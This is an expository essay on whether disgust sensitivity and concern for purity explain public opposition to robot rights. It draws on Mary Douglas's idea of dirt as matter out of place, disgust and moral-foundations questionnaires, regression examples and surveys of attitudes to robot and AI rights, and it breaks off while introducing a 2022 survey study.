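# Disgust, Purity and Opposition to Robot Rights

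## Robot rights, disgust and two explanations of opposition

Robot rights are moral or legal protections and entitlements that a robot or other AI system would hold for its own sake. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over them since at least the 1980s. In 2016, the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might have the status of "electronic persons". A coalition of politicians, AI researchers, industry leaders and ethicists replied with an open letter of concern, according to *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022), a survey study of public attitudes. Most of this debate is about whether robots should have rights, but psychologists ask why some people reject the idea.

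Suppose a legislature considers a bill that would make it a crime to torture a household robot, and a voter opposes it. An engineer he trusts tells him that the robot suffers when its owner burns it. He believes her but still opposes the bill.

Many people would reject robot rights because they think machines do not feel. This mind-attribution explanation does not fit the voter, who has just accepted that the machine feels. Perhaps he thinks a law protecting a robot classes it with humans, and finds that improper or even faintly disgusting. On this category-violation explanation, people reject robot rights because granting them mixes categories they think should stay separate. The voter's case does not prove this explanation, since he may worry about the cost of enforcement or believe on principle that law exists for humans. If the explanation is right for many people, those who are easily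 disgusted or care a great deal about purity should oppose robot rights more than others do.

### What robot rights cover

Some proposed rights are close to animal welfare law, and others would make a robot a citizen. Mays, Cummings and Katz published a questionnaire on robot rights in 2024, and HRI Scale Database's *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* (2025) reproduces its thirty items. Nineteen concern rights, including the rights to vote, serve on juries, sue, draw pay, form trade unions, marry or adopt other robots, and decide when to shut down. None is a plain ban on cruelty. Someone who would jail a person for torturing a robot but thinks robot jurors are absurd could therefore score as a firm opponent of robot rights.

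*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* covers a wider range, with twenty rights adapted from human rights covenants, a draft declaration on animal rights and the rights of corporations to fit the apparent needs of machines. The right to food becomes a right to energy, health becomes updates and maintenance, education becomes new capabilities, and freedom from torture becomes freedom from abuse. Killing becomes indefinite termination, because a robot that only loses power can resume when the power returns.

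A person can support some of the rights on this list and oppose others. Animals feel pain and nobody proposes to give them the vote, so someone can consistently accept that a robot suffers, support a law against cruelty to it and oppose letting it vote. Someone can also support legal rights for robots while believing that they feel nothing. Companies feel nothing but can own property and sign contracts, because their legal personhood serves human interests. Some lawyers want a similar status for robots so that somebody is liable when one causes damage. Such rights are not really for the robot's own sake, but surveys often list them with rights that are.

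Moral consideration is broader than rights. It means giving weight to an entity's interests or treatment for its own sake, with or without legal backing. Banks and Bowman built a scale for it in 2023, and the items in HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) range from engaging a robot in conversation to treating it as an equal. Many studies measure something like this, and a finding about respect for robots does not apply to robot voting without further argument.

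### Disgust, purity, mind and category

*Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* traces most modern definitions of disgust to Angyal's, which is revulsion at the thought of taking something offensive into the mouth. Disgust sensitivity is a person's stable tendency to feel disgust easily or strongly, which researchers measure by questionnaire. It differs from the disgust that someone might feel at a particular robot. One common questionnaire separates pathogen disgust (at sources of infection), sexual disgust (at unwanted sexual contact or acts) and moral disgust (at breaches of social rules).

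Purity is a moral concern with sanctity, degradation, chastity and naturalness. A person with a strong concern for purity may condemn an act as degrading even when it hurts nobody. In the theory of moral foundations, which Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, summarises, it appears under the name of sanctity alongside care, fairness, loyalty and authority, and people differ in how much weight each one gets. (Whether the questionnaires capture purity cleanly is a matter of dispute.)

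Mind attribution is the judgment that an entity can feel, which psychologists call experience, or can think and act, which they call agency. Experience seems most directly relevant to the right to be protected from abuse, and agency to the rights to vote and make contracts.

A category violation blurs a boundary that people treat as fixed, here the one between human and machine. *Extraordinary entities*, a paper on lay beliefs about robots, calls them "category-defying" because they are machines, yet they move by themselves, display emotions and form social relationships.

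A robot carries no infection and makes no sexual advances, so it is not obvious why someone who is disgusted by mouldy bread should oppose legal rights for robots. The category-violation explanation is an attempt to account for this connection between disgust and political views.

### What it means for a trait to predict an attitude

Psychologists say that a trait predicts an attitude when people who score higher on the trait tend to score higher (or lower) on the attitude. The trait need not cause the attitude, since age, religion or politics might influence both.

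The usual tool is regression, which fits an equation to people's answers:

opposition = a + b × disgust sensitivity + c × mind attribution + error

The coefficient b is the expected difference in opposition between two people who attribute the same amount of mind to the machine but sit one point apart on disgust sensitivity. If b is 0.3 and opposition is scored from 1 to 7, the more disgust-prone person is expected to be 0.3 points more opposed. If b is zero, no difference is expected, and if b is negative, the more disgust-prone person is expected to be less opposed. Some studies score support for robot rights instead, which flips the sign. Every estimate has a margin of error, and if that range includes zero, the data are compatible with no link.

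Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often report a standardised coefficient, β, which expresses the link in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). With a modest β of 0.2, a person one standard deviation above average in disgust sensitivity is predicted to be 0.2 standard deviations more opposed to robot rights than average. If disgust is the only predictor, β equals the correlation, and its square is the share of the variation in opposition associated with disgust, which here is 4%.

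Adding mind attribution to the equation can change the picture a lot. Take some invented numbers. Disgust sensitivity correlates at 0.20 with opposition, mind attribution correlates at −0.50 with opposition, and disgust-prone people attribute less mind to machines, with a correlation of −0.40. The standardised coefficient for disgust is then

(0.20 − 0.50 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) = 0

and the link has vanished. Replace −0.40 with −0.10 and the coefficient is about 0.15, so most of the link survives.

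Disgust could still cause opposition to robot rights when its coefficient is zero. Disgust at the machine might lead people to conclude that it cannot feel, and that conclusion might lead them to oppose its rights. Conversely, the coefficient can be above zero even if disgust has no influence of its own. Suppose the survey question about minds correlates at only 0.8 with what people actually believe. In the same example, the coefficient for disgust then comes out at about 0.08 instead of zero. A small remaining coefficient may therefore reflect only a poor measure of mind attribution.

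### Pollution as matter out of place

The mind-attribution explanation has a background in philosophy. Singer argued in the 1970s that we have moral obligations to animals because they can suffer, and writers on robot rights have mostly followed his reasoning. The category-violation explanation comes from anthropology.

In *Purity and Danger*, Douglas (1966) tried to explain why societies treat certain foods, substances and contacts as unclean. Many of her examples are domestic: shoes are not dirty in themselves, but putting them on the dining table is, as is getting food on a shirt. She also recalled being unable to relax in a spotless bathroom in an old house, which had been made by putting a door at each end of a corridor and still held books, gardening tools and a row of gumboots. She concluded that dirt is "matter out of place", a definition that *Mary Douglas*, an introduction to her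 thought, traces to well before her time. Dirt therefore exists only where there is a system of places. In her words, pollution behaviour condemns "any object or idea likely to confuse or contradict cherished classifications".

Douglas applied this to the food laws of Leviticus. For a people of herders, proper livestock had cloven hooves and chewed the cud. The pig has cloven hooves but does not chew the cud, so it fits no class and is unclean. Leviticus also forbids breeding cattle with a different kind, sowing a field with two kinds of seed and wearing cloth made of two materials. Douglas took holiness in Leviticus to require that people keep the categories of creation distinct. In a 2002 preface she called her explanation of the food laws a major mistake, but her argument about shoes and tables does not depend on that explanation.

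She also described how societies may avoid things that fit no category, destroy them, declare them dangerous or relabel them. The Nuer of Sudan, for example, treated a monstrous birth as a baby hippopotamus born to humans by accident, and gently laid it in the river where it belonged. Insisting that a robot is only an appliance, however it behaves, could be a similar kind of relabelling.

Later writers used this idea to explain revulsion. *Crossing Species Boundaries* (2003) asks why people recoil from creatures made of both human and animal cells when biology offers no sharp line around the human species. One answer is that such creatures remind people of bestiality. The paper argues that this is a weak explanation and favors Douglas's, in which a being that is neither clearly human nor clearly animal threatens a boundary that sets humans apart. It adds Stout's view that the strength of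 the repugnance depends on how sharp and socially significant the boundary is. *Blurred boundaries* offers a similar explanation of Britain's 1990 ban on human–animal hybrids and suggests that the same fear lies behind the taboos on incest and bestiality.

Belk, in *Comprendre le robot*, proposes using Douglas to understand the ambiguous category that robots occupy. Some objections to robot rights also sound very much like reactions to an attack on Douglas's cherished classifications. Sentience Institute's *The moral consideration of artificial entities appendix* summarises a paper in which accepting such rights poses "the most existential and ontological threat to humanity and all of nature".

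The inference from human–animal embryos to robot rights may be a little too quick, however. A human–animal embryo mixes living material, while a robot that gains rights crosses only a legal boundary. Sex with a robot, or the transfer of a human mind into a computer, comes much closer to the mixtures that Douglas and her successors had in mind. Disgust might predict opposition to those practices without predicting opposition to robot voting.

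Douglas also never offered a theory of disgust. She hardly used the word, as *Mary Douglas* points out, and did not regard the book as an account of emotions. She warned against treating public institutions as if they had developed the way one person's spontaneous reactions do, and she thought ambiguity could produce laughter or pleasure as well as revulsion. So a questionnaire about individual disgust tests a psychological theory that other people have built on her work, rather than testing her own ideas directly.

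Curtis, de Barra and Aunger (2011), in *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour*, give a biological account of disgust as an evolved defence against infection, which cultures then extend symbolically to rules about purity and pollution. Douglas deliberately set germs aside, arguing that people avoided dirt long before they knew about bacteria. Either account could explain disgust at a hygienic robot, but the biological one makes it easier to see why a measure of squeamishness about infection might be related to opposition to robot rights.

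### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations give different answers to questions that researchers can put to the test.

| Question | Mind-attribution explanation | Category-violation explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does opposition fall when people learn that a machine feels? | Yes | Little, and it may even rise |
| Does disgust still predict opposition with mind attribution held constant? | No | Yes |
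| Do mixed or humanlike cases provoke more opposition than plain machines? | No, and perhaps less | Yes |

Opposition might rise in the first row because a machine that feels is a more thorough mixture than one that does not. Experiments on machine feeling depend on whether participants believe what they read. If a participant doubts that the robot suffers, the mind-attribution explanation predicts that their opposition will not change. If participants do believe it and opposition still does not change, the cause could be substratism, which means giving an entity less moral consideration because of the material it is made of. Pauketat compares it to speciesism. A substratist may rank silicon below flesh without feeling disgust or anxiety about boundaries.

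The test in the second row can also fail, because a person can object to a category violation without feeling disgust. *Crossing Species Boundaries* ultimately makes such an objection to part-human animals, arguing that we would have no clear way to work out what we owe them and that our existing treatment of animals and people would also come into question. Someone who feels no disgust at robots might object to them on the same grounds. A zero coefficient for disgust would therefore count against the version of the explanation in which category violations lead to opposition by provoking disgust, but not against the version in which people object without disgust.

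In 1970 Mori proposed the uncanny valley, a dip in people's liking for artificial figures that look nearly but not quite human. Schoenherr and Burleigh (2015), in *Uncanny sociocultural categories*, connect it with Douglas's work on animals that fit no class, such as the flying squirrel, but they suspect that the underlying problem is unfamiliarity. If so, the discomfort should fade as people meet more robots, whereas there is no particular reason to expect this if it comes from a fixed moral boundary. A person may also dislike looking at a robot and still think the law should protect it from being hurt.

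Both explanations could be true. Some people may care about feeling and others about boundaries, or one person may oppose a cruelty law because he thinks robots feel nothing and robot marriage because he thinks marriage is for humans. Learning that a machine feels would then remove only some of the opposition, and the coefficient on disgust would shrink but not reach zero. The two explanations could also work in sequence. Someone uneasy about where a robot belongs might settle the matter, much as the Nuer did, by deciding that it is only a machine and so cannot feel. If asked why he opposed robot rights, he would sincerely say that robots cannot feel.

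## What disgust and purity questionnaires measure

The questionnaires psychologists use to measure proneness to disgust and concern for purity contain no questions about machines. The meaning of a link between these scores and opposition to robot rights therefore depends heavily on what the questions are.

### The disgust scales

Joshua Tybur's Three-Domain Disgust Scale has 21 items, seven each for pathogen, sexual and moral disgust. Respondents read a short description and rate how disgusting they find it. Laakasuo, Sundvall and Drosinou (2017), in *Individual Differences in Moral Disgust Do Not Predict Utilitarian Judgments*, scored the answers from 1 (not at all disgusting) to 7 (very disgusting). A pathogen item is stepping on dog poop, a sexual item is hearing two strangers having sex, and a moral item is shoplifting a candy bar. Each domain gets its own score. (Someone might give the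 shoplifter a 7 out of plain disapproval, without any revulsion, so it is not obvious that the moral items measure disgust at all.)

Scoring sexual, moral and pathogen disgust separately can reveal differences that a total score would mostly miss. Laakasuo and colleagues gave the scale to 1,391 people, most of them in Finland, along with twelve dilemmas about harming one person to save others, such as pushing a bystander off a footbridge in front of a trolley. People high in sexual disgust found these acts less acceptable, while moral disgust had no association with the answers. Pathogen disgust was associated with slightly more acceptance, but that association disappeared in an ordinary regression.

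Many studies use an older questionnaire, the Disgust Scale–Revised. Its 25 items cover core disgust (e.g. vomit), contamination (e.g. drinking from an acquaintance's glass) and reminders that humans are animals (e.g. corpses). It has no items on sex.

### The purity items

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has thirty items, six per foundation. In one half, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One of the purity considerations is whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. In the other half, they rate their agreement with statements, again from 0 to 5. One purity statement is "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." The other two are that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural and that chastity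 is a virtue. The purity score is the sum of the six purity answers and ranges from 0 to 30.

In 2023 Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a revised version of the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and the original questionnaire had often performed badly in non-WEIRD societies. The team wrote 116 new statements and cut them to 36 over a series of surveys covering 25 populations. They split fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations with six items each. They also dropped the relevance questions, which had made scores less consistent. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). One new purity item compares the human body to a temple with something sacred inside, and the purity items still cover chastity.

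Old and new purity scores correlate at 0.76. That is close, but a finding with one version need not hold with the other.

### Why disgust might spread to harmless things

The usual explanation for why traits as seemingly unrelated as a dislike of dog dirt and a belief in chastity might go together builds on the view that disgust is a defence against infection. Germs are invisible, so people have to rely on signs such as sores, bad smells or a strange appearance. Shunning a healthy stranger does little harm, while sharing food with an infected one may be fatal, so evolution should favour a system that gives many false alarms. Psychologists call this the behavioural immune system. *The Association Between Disgust Sensitivity and Negative Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) says that this system tends to over-generalise, responding to superficial cues so that people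 recoil from things that carry no infection.

Moral foundations theory traces the concern for purity, including chastity, piety and the natural order, to the same avoidance of disease. Something harmless but odd can then feel contaminating, and so seem wrong.

A humanoid robot with lifelike skin and jerky movements could plausibly set off a false alarm of this kind. But that disgust would help explain opposition to a robot's right to own property only if it also carried over from the machine to the legal proposal.

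Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* that disease avoidance explains, at best, only some purity concerns. They point out that children playing in dirt are exposed to plenty of germs, yet nobody thinks the children are immoral. They also cite evidence that religious violations do not produce the queasiness that goes with avoiding disease.

### How closely disgust and purity go together

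Disgust sensitivity correlates moderately with purity scores. Atari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 with the revised purity score in a mostly American sample, and Wang and colleagues found 0.26 among 452 Chinese undergraduates who answered the original questionnaire. Squaring these figures shows that disgust sensitivity accounts for only 16% and 7% of the variation in purity scores. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) pooled 512 estimates from 72,443 people in *Specificity Versus Generality* and found an average correlation of 0.23 between disgust and moral judgment in general.

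Disgust sensitivity also correlates with moral foundations other than purity. In the data that Atari and colleagues collected, it correlated with authority (0.31), loyalty (0.30) and care (0.17). Among the Chinese students too, the correlation was strongest for purity and positive for every other foundation. Response habits may partly explain this pattern. If most items on two questionnaires run in the same direction, anyone who tends to choose high numbers will score high on both.

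Purity scores correlated much more strongly with religiosity (0.72) and right-wing authoritarianism (0.73) than with disgust. Right-wing authoritarianism combines deference to established authorities, support for traditional values and hostility to outsiders. If purity scores predict opposition to robot rights, religiosity is at least as plausible an explanation as disgust.

### Attitudes to homosexuality as a precedent

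Psychologists have studied disgust and homosexuality for much longer than disgust and robots. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 17 studies in which disgust-prone people were more negative toward gay men, with an average effect of 0.64 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.3. Hardly anyone disputes this link, but researchers disagree about what it means.

One account is that disgust produces prejudice by sharpening the boundary between one's own group and others, strengthening support for social hierarchy and making low-status groups seem less human. On this account, gay people are affected because many heterosexuals see them as a low-status outside group. A second account, called "sexual conservatism", is that disgust-prone people hold traditional views about sex in general, and their attitude to gay people is one result among several. The accounts are compatible,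 but the second also predicts that disgust-prone people will dislike anyone who threatens traditional sexual morality, gay or not, and feel warmly toward its defenders.

Crawford, Inbar and Maloney (2014), in *Disgust sensitivity selectively predicts attitudes toward groups*, surveyed 236 Americans, who completed the Disgust Scale–Revised and then rated 18 groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Five groups threatened traditional sexual morality, including feminists, pro-choice activists and sexually active young people. Four upheld it, including Evangelical Christians and young people who wait until marriage. The researchers also included left-wing and right-wing groups with no particular connection to sex, such as gun-control and gun-rights activists, to check whether disgust-prone people simply liked the right and disliked the left.

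Each extra point on the seven-point disgust scale went with about 3.6 degrees less warmth toward the threatening groups and about as much extra warmth toward the upholding ones. Disgust was not significantly linked to average warmth toward the other left-wing and right-wing groups. Contamination disgust accounted for most of the effect, correlating at −0.30 with warmth toward the threatening groups. Since the disgust scale has no sexual items, overlapping questions cannot explain the result. A general aversion to outsiders does not easily explain why more squeamish people felt warmer toward Evangelicals.

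The results for individual groups fit the sexual conservatism account less neatly. Disgust-prone participants were also colder toward illegal immigrants (−0.19) and the Occupy Wall Street protesters (−0.22), and neither group has much to do with sex. Contamination disgust was unrelated to warmth toward young people who wait until marriage to have sex (−0.01), although few groups uphold traditional sexual morality more plainly. The sexual conservatism account seems to explain a good part of the link, but the coldness toward immigrants means the prejudice account could still be partly right.

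Wang and colleagues asked whether purity connects disgust with disapproval of homosexuality. In their model, each extra point of disgust sensitivity was associated with 0.08 more points of purity, and each extra point of purity with 1.5 more points of disapproval on an 80-point scale. Purity therefore accounted for 0.12 points (0.08 × 1.5) of the total 0.29-point association between disgust sensitivity and disapproval, or about 42%, while authority accounted for none.

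The students answered all the questions in one survey, so the results don't establish this causal chain, and the same numbers would fit a different order. A student who already disapproves of homosexuality may agree with statements about chastity for that reason. The purity items also had an internal consistency of only 0.51 in this sample, where researchers usually want at least 0.70. Such noise normally makes a path look weaker than it is, so 42% may be too low if the chain is real.

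The precedent suggests two patterns to look for with robots. If disgust makes people recoil from robots as such, disgust-prone people should oppose every robot right to some degree. If disgust-prone people are instead defending traditional morality, they should object most to rights involving marriage, sex or the family. They might strongly oppose robot marriage, for example, but have no opinion about a law against burning robots.

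### Whether purity is one thing

All this assumes that a purity score measures something in particular, but Gray and colleagues deny that it does. They collected the 158 papers published between 1990 and 2019 that defined moral purity and sorted the definitions into about nine meanings.

| Meaning of purity | Share of papers | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding what disgusts people | 87% | Doing something revolting |
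| Avoiding germs | 82% | Eating rotten meat |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 78% | Incest |
| Keeping to the natural order | 55% | Doing something unnatural |
| Respecting God | 51% | Ignoring religious teaching |
| Spiritual integrity | 50% | Signing away one's soul |
| Self-control | 25% | Giving in to one's desires |
| Not being immoral in general | 23% | Lying or gossiping |
| Not thinking immoral thoughts | 15% | Entertaining impure thoughts |

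The average definition combined between three and four of these, and in 116 papers the definition did not fully match what the researchers measured. About three quarters of the definitions contrasted purity with harm. Gray and colleagues think this contrast caused the problem, because purity became a name for whatever people condemn that does not obviously hurt anyone, and there is no reason to expect all those things to have one cause.

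They also argue that purity overlaps so much with other things that it may have little content of its own. Researchers' examples of impure acts, such as eating pizza off a corpse, are much weirder than their examples of harmful acts, and when studies match the acts for weirdness and severity, the differences between impurity and harm disappear. Atheists score low on an item about God's approval, however much they care about purity in other respects. Conservatives score higher on items about chastity, but liberals might well score higher on a questionnaire about pollution or juice cleanses. They cite evidence that a shared religious factor accounts for the link between purity scores and opposition to stem-cell research, the case most like robot rights.

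They emphasize the overlap with harm most. When participants rated a set of supposedly harmful and supposedly impure acts, the ratings of harm and impurity correlated at 0.89, and participants judged the harmful acts to be more impure than the supposedly impure ones. People may often use "impure" to mean just "bad".

The founders of moral foundations theory defend purity in a response published by SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists. They say that Gray and co-authors attack a theory nobody holds, in which each foundation is a sealed mental module and an act that seems both degrading and harmful refutes the theory. The founders say they only ever proposed modules in a much weaker sense. This is a fair answer to the point about overlapping judgments, but it does not address the nine meanings of purity.

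Other replies are empirical. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, defended purity on a topic where harm seems the obvious explanation. Inbar and co-authors (2016) objected that Gray and Schein had treated all opposition to genetically modified food as moral. They separated out the "absolutists", who would oppose it whatever the risks and benefits. An increase of one standard deviation in disgust multiplied the odds of being an absolutist rather than an ordinary opponent by about 1.7, compared with about 1.35 for perceived risk. This supports disgust as an explanation more than it supports the purity questionnaire, but the method would work well for robot rights, where researchers could ask opponents of a right whether any evidence about its consequences would change their minds.

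The revised questionnaire's six purity items have high internal consistency (0.86). Purity scores on it correlate at only 0.11 with care scores on the old one, so people who care a lot about purity are not simply people who care a lot about harm. They may still see more harm in a particular act, which is what the figure of 0.89 concerns. But purity scores also correlate at 0.72 with religiosity, as the critics would expect. On balance, the critics seem right that purity has no single meaning, and the defenders seem right that the scores measure something other than a general concern about harm.

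### Making people disgusted in the laboratory

Unlike questionnaires, experiments can in principle show that disgust causes moral condemnation. From the 2000s onward, psychologists seated participants at dirty desks, showed them revolting videos or released foul smells, then asked them to judge moral violations unrelated to the source of disgust. Several well-known studies reported harsher judgments.

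*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) pooled 50 studies of this question, including unpublished ones. Disgusted participants judged more harshly by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small difference. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the estimate to −0.01, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.10. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, but the correction would have to be far off for the original claim to hold.

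Later work has mostly weakened the case for it. Gray and colleagues cite a large-scale replication that found little sign of any effect, and Laurent and Li, in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024), list further studies that cast doubt on it. Gray and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers used propranolol, a beta-blocker, to reduce participants' bodily arousal. If gut feelings drive the condemnation of impure acts, the drug should have softened that condemnation. It had no direct effect, though people who found the acts less disgusting judged them less harshly.

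Disgust at a smell in the room is very different from disgust at the thing one is judging. Laurent and Li tested something closer to the second kind. In their first experiment, 275 participants read about a man named John who snacked on either chips or dead skin from his own feet while watching television. John then committed an offence, such as shoplifting. Participants who had read about the dead skin rated his character as more immoral, at 4.59 against 3.72 on a seven-point scale, but they did not rate the offence itself as significantly worse or want to punish him more. They may also have inferred something about John from his habit, so this is not a clean test of disgust as a feeling. Still, if disgust at robots works in a similar way, it could lower people's opinion of the robot without much changing their view of the law.

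The experiments on attitudes toward gay men appear to be an exception. In the meta-analysis that Wang and colleagues cite, induced disgust increased negativity toward gay men by 0.77 standard deviations, seven times the uncorrected figure for moral judgment in general. Induced disgust may matter when people already associate the target with disgust, but an effect so much larger than those in the wider literature also deserves some suspicion.

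### What a purity coefficient can and cannot show

If a survey found that purity scores predict opposition to robot rights even with mind attribution held constant, the scores would help identify opponents. The finding would not show that disgust or an objection to category violations caused their opposition.

Religion is the most serious difficulty. Take some invented correlations with opposition, 0.30 for purity and 0.35 for religiosity, and the real correlation of 0.72 between the two. With both in the equation, the standardised coefficient for purity is

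(0.30 − 0.35 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.10

which is a third of what it was. The overlap also makes the margin of error about 44% wider than it would be if the two were unrelated, so a modest survey could easily miss what remains. Leaving religiosity out is no solution, because purity then gets the credit for everything religious people have in common. But putting it in may go too far the other way. If religious upbringing leads people to oppose robot rights *by* teaching them to care about purity, the adjustment removes part of the very influence that the researchers were looking for.

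A similar problem arises when a study averages loyalty, authority and purity into one "binding" score. The three correlate strongly, and the average doesn't show whether opponents of robot rights care about degradation or just respect tradition.

A coefficient on disgust sensitivity may reflect a general tendency to react strongly, rather than disgust in particular. Landy and Piazza found in four studies that disgust-prone people also differ in their judgments of competence, imprudent behaviour and aesthetic matters, and that sensitivity to other emotions predicts moral judgments too. A survey on robot rights could check for this by measuring sensitivity to another emotion and asking about something people don't usually moralise, such as an ugly building.

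A person who thinks robot marriage is unnatural will tend to agree with the purity item that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural, so the shared wording produces a correlation that is close to a restatement of his opinion. Yet this item is also the closest of the purity items to Douglas's idea of matter out of place, since chastity and God's approval have no particular connection with the line between human and machine. Researchers who want to test the category-violation explanation would do better to ask about that line directly and to report the purity items one by one. If the item about God predicted opposition and the item about unnatural acts did not, the total score would appear to support the explanation even though the answers to the individual items did not.

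## Surveys of who opposes robot rights

No published survey appears to have tested whether people who are easily disgusted, or who care a great deal about purity, are more opposed to robot rights. To test this, researchers would measure participants' disgust sensitivity or score their concern for purity separately, ask the same people which rights robots should have, and analyze the answers together in one regression. Researchers have surveyed attitudes to robot rights without measuring disgust sensitivity. When they have measured something close to it, they have asked about a robot's looks instead of its rights.

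MacDorman and Entezari (2015) looked for personality traits associated with finding androids (robots built to look like people) eerie. People rated androids as eerier if they scored high on animal-reminder sensitivity, the discomfort at corpses and similar things that the Disgust Scale–Revised also covers. Religious fundamentalists were also more sensitive to the uncanny valley. In the researchers' model, this link was indirect, through fundamentalists' attitudes to robots in general, while the link with animal-reminder sensitivity was direct. However, finding androids eerie does not necessarily mean opposing rights for robots, such as the right to own property.

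Even if disgust scores did predict opposition to robot rights, disgust might not be the reason. Inbar and co-authors had linked disgust to absolutist opposition to genetically modified food, and *What lies beneath?* (Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman, 2017) found the link again with a widely used disgust questionnaire. The study then measured separately people's tendencies to be disgusted and to feel creeped out by strange, subtly deviant events. The tendency to feel creeped out, which the paper classes as fear, predicted absolutist opposition, and disgust did not do so independently. A humanoid robot seems much more likely to creep people out than to disgust them, so a link between disgust scores and opposition to robot rights could easily reflect fear.

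### How surveys measure opposition

Opposition depends heavily on the question asked. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, covers five surveys in which 9.4% to 70% of participants agreed that artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future. The questions, countries and samples all differed, and some participants were members of the World Transhumanist Association, so the range is weak evidence of public opinion. On legal rights, *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* reports that surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand have generally found only a minority in favour.

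*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) surveyed attitudes to individual rights. On average, participants opposed every right except the one against cruel punishment and treatment, and they opposed the right to hold assets and the right to life most strongly. It made no difference whether the question was about an AI or a robot, and describing the machine as completely autonomous reduced opposition by only about 0.1 standard deviations. People over 34, conservatives and people with negative attitudes to robots were more opposed than others.

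The exception for cruelty is odd. If people oppose robot rights because machines feel nothing, a ban on cruelty should seem as pointless to them as a right to life. If they oppose rights because legal protection puts a machine in the wrong category, the ban does that too. Perhaps they want the ban because they think cruelty to a robot is bad for whoever commits it.

People also become more willing to grant rights after reading about non-human entities that already have legal personhood, according to *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*. This fits the category-violation explanation, since such examples weaken the idea that legal rights are only for humans. But they also show that an entity can have rights without feeling anything, which could just as easily sway someone who objected because robots do not feel.

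The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database, would suit a test of disgust better than any single question. It has nineteen rights items, each answered on a seven-point scale. Three concern family life: consenting to a partnership with another robot, marrying one and adopting one. Disgust-prone people who are defending traditional morality should oppose those three rights more than other respondents do, while those who find robots themselves repellent should show stronger opposition on all nineteen. Averaging all the items would hide this difference.

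Six other items on the scale are about whether it is OK to create robots with certain abilities. Five describe robots that outdo people, for example by lifting more or thinking faster, and one describes robots "that can move like people". People already accept forklifts, which lift more than anyone can. The category-violation explanation predicts that people with a strong concern for the human–machine boundary will object more to the robot that moves like a person, whereas people who simply fear powerful machines should object more to the other five.

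The Perceived Moral Patiency Scale, also in the HRI Scale Database, sorts its items by moral foundation. For example, it puts "This robot should be respected" under authority. That item measures how someone thinks people should treat the robot, not how much authority matters in that person's own morality. Results for the scale's "authority" or "fairness" items therefore do not show how much those foundations matter to opponents of robot rights.

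### Beliefs about robot minds

*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* surveyed 439 people about which rights they would grant robots and which reasons for doing so they found convincing. The rights fell into two groups, sociopolitical and robot-specific. Participants were more willing to grant robots energy and updates than votes and property, though some may have had owners' interests in mind, since owners also benefit when their robots are charged. The reasons also fell into two groups, one about cognition and one about compassion. Willingness to grant rights depended on the cognitive and emotional capacities that people believed robots had or would one day have.

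That result fits the mind-attribution explanation, but the survey could hardly have produced evidence for the rival one. The researchers took 21 reasons from the academic debate, including suffering, pleasure, decision-making, super-intelligence, love, humanlike looks and convenience, and all of them are reasons *for* granting rights. Someone who thinks that rights belong to humans whatever a machine feels could only mark every one as unconvincing, and someone who is sure that robots will never feel or think anything might give very similar answers. The item on humanlike looks comes closest to the issue of categories, but a person who finds humanlike robots improper would need a way to mark it as a reason against rights.

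Other surveys have asked people to suppose the machine is sentient, meaning that it can have good and bad experiences. In late 2021, the research organisation Sentience Institute questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,232 Americans for its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. About 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48% agreed that they deserve a place in the moral circle, the set of beings to which people give moral consideration. In the 2023 wave, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient.

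So most Americans do not support legal rights for a machine even when they are asked to assume that it feels. This is only limited evidence against the mind-attribution explanation, although the assumption removes the usual objection that machines cannot feel. The 62% who did not express support include people with no firm view, and others may not have believed in a sentient machine just because a questionnaire mentioned one. "Legal rights" could also mean anything from a cruelty law to the vote. Experiments that give people different information about what a machine can feel are a better test.

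In the 2021 wave, about 58% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, 63% a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 65% a ban on robot–human hybrids. This fits the category-violation explanation, which predicts more hostility to mixtures of human and machine than to machines that feel, but the gap is only five to seven points. People could also support each ban for different reasons. For example, someone might want to ban sentient AI to spare it from suffering.

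Sentience Institute's 2023 indices cover moral concern, caution, activism, treatment, protection from malevolence, mind perception and perceived threat, but not disgust or purity. *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* pooled 2,401 responses from the two waves and found that mind perception predicted all six forecasts it examined, including cruelty to AI and campaigns for AI rights. These forecasts are about society, however, and a person who expects cruelty to AI may still oppose it.

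### Substratism and feelings toward AI

When planning the first AIMS wave, Sentience Institute named perceived threat and "substratist or supremacist attitudes" as possible sources of opposition. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, measured both threat and substratism, along with about a dozen other traits and beliefs. This is the closest any survey has come to testing disgust as a predictor. They recruited 300 Americans online and analysed the answers of 283, who leaned liberal.

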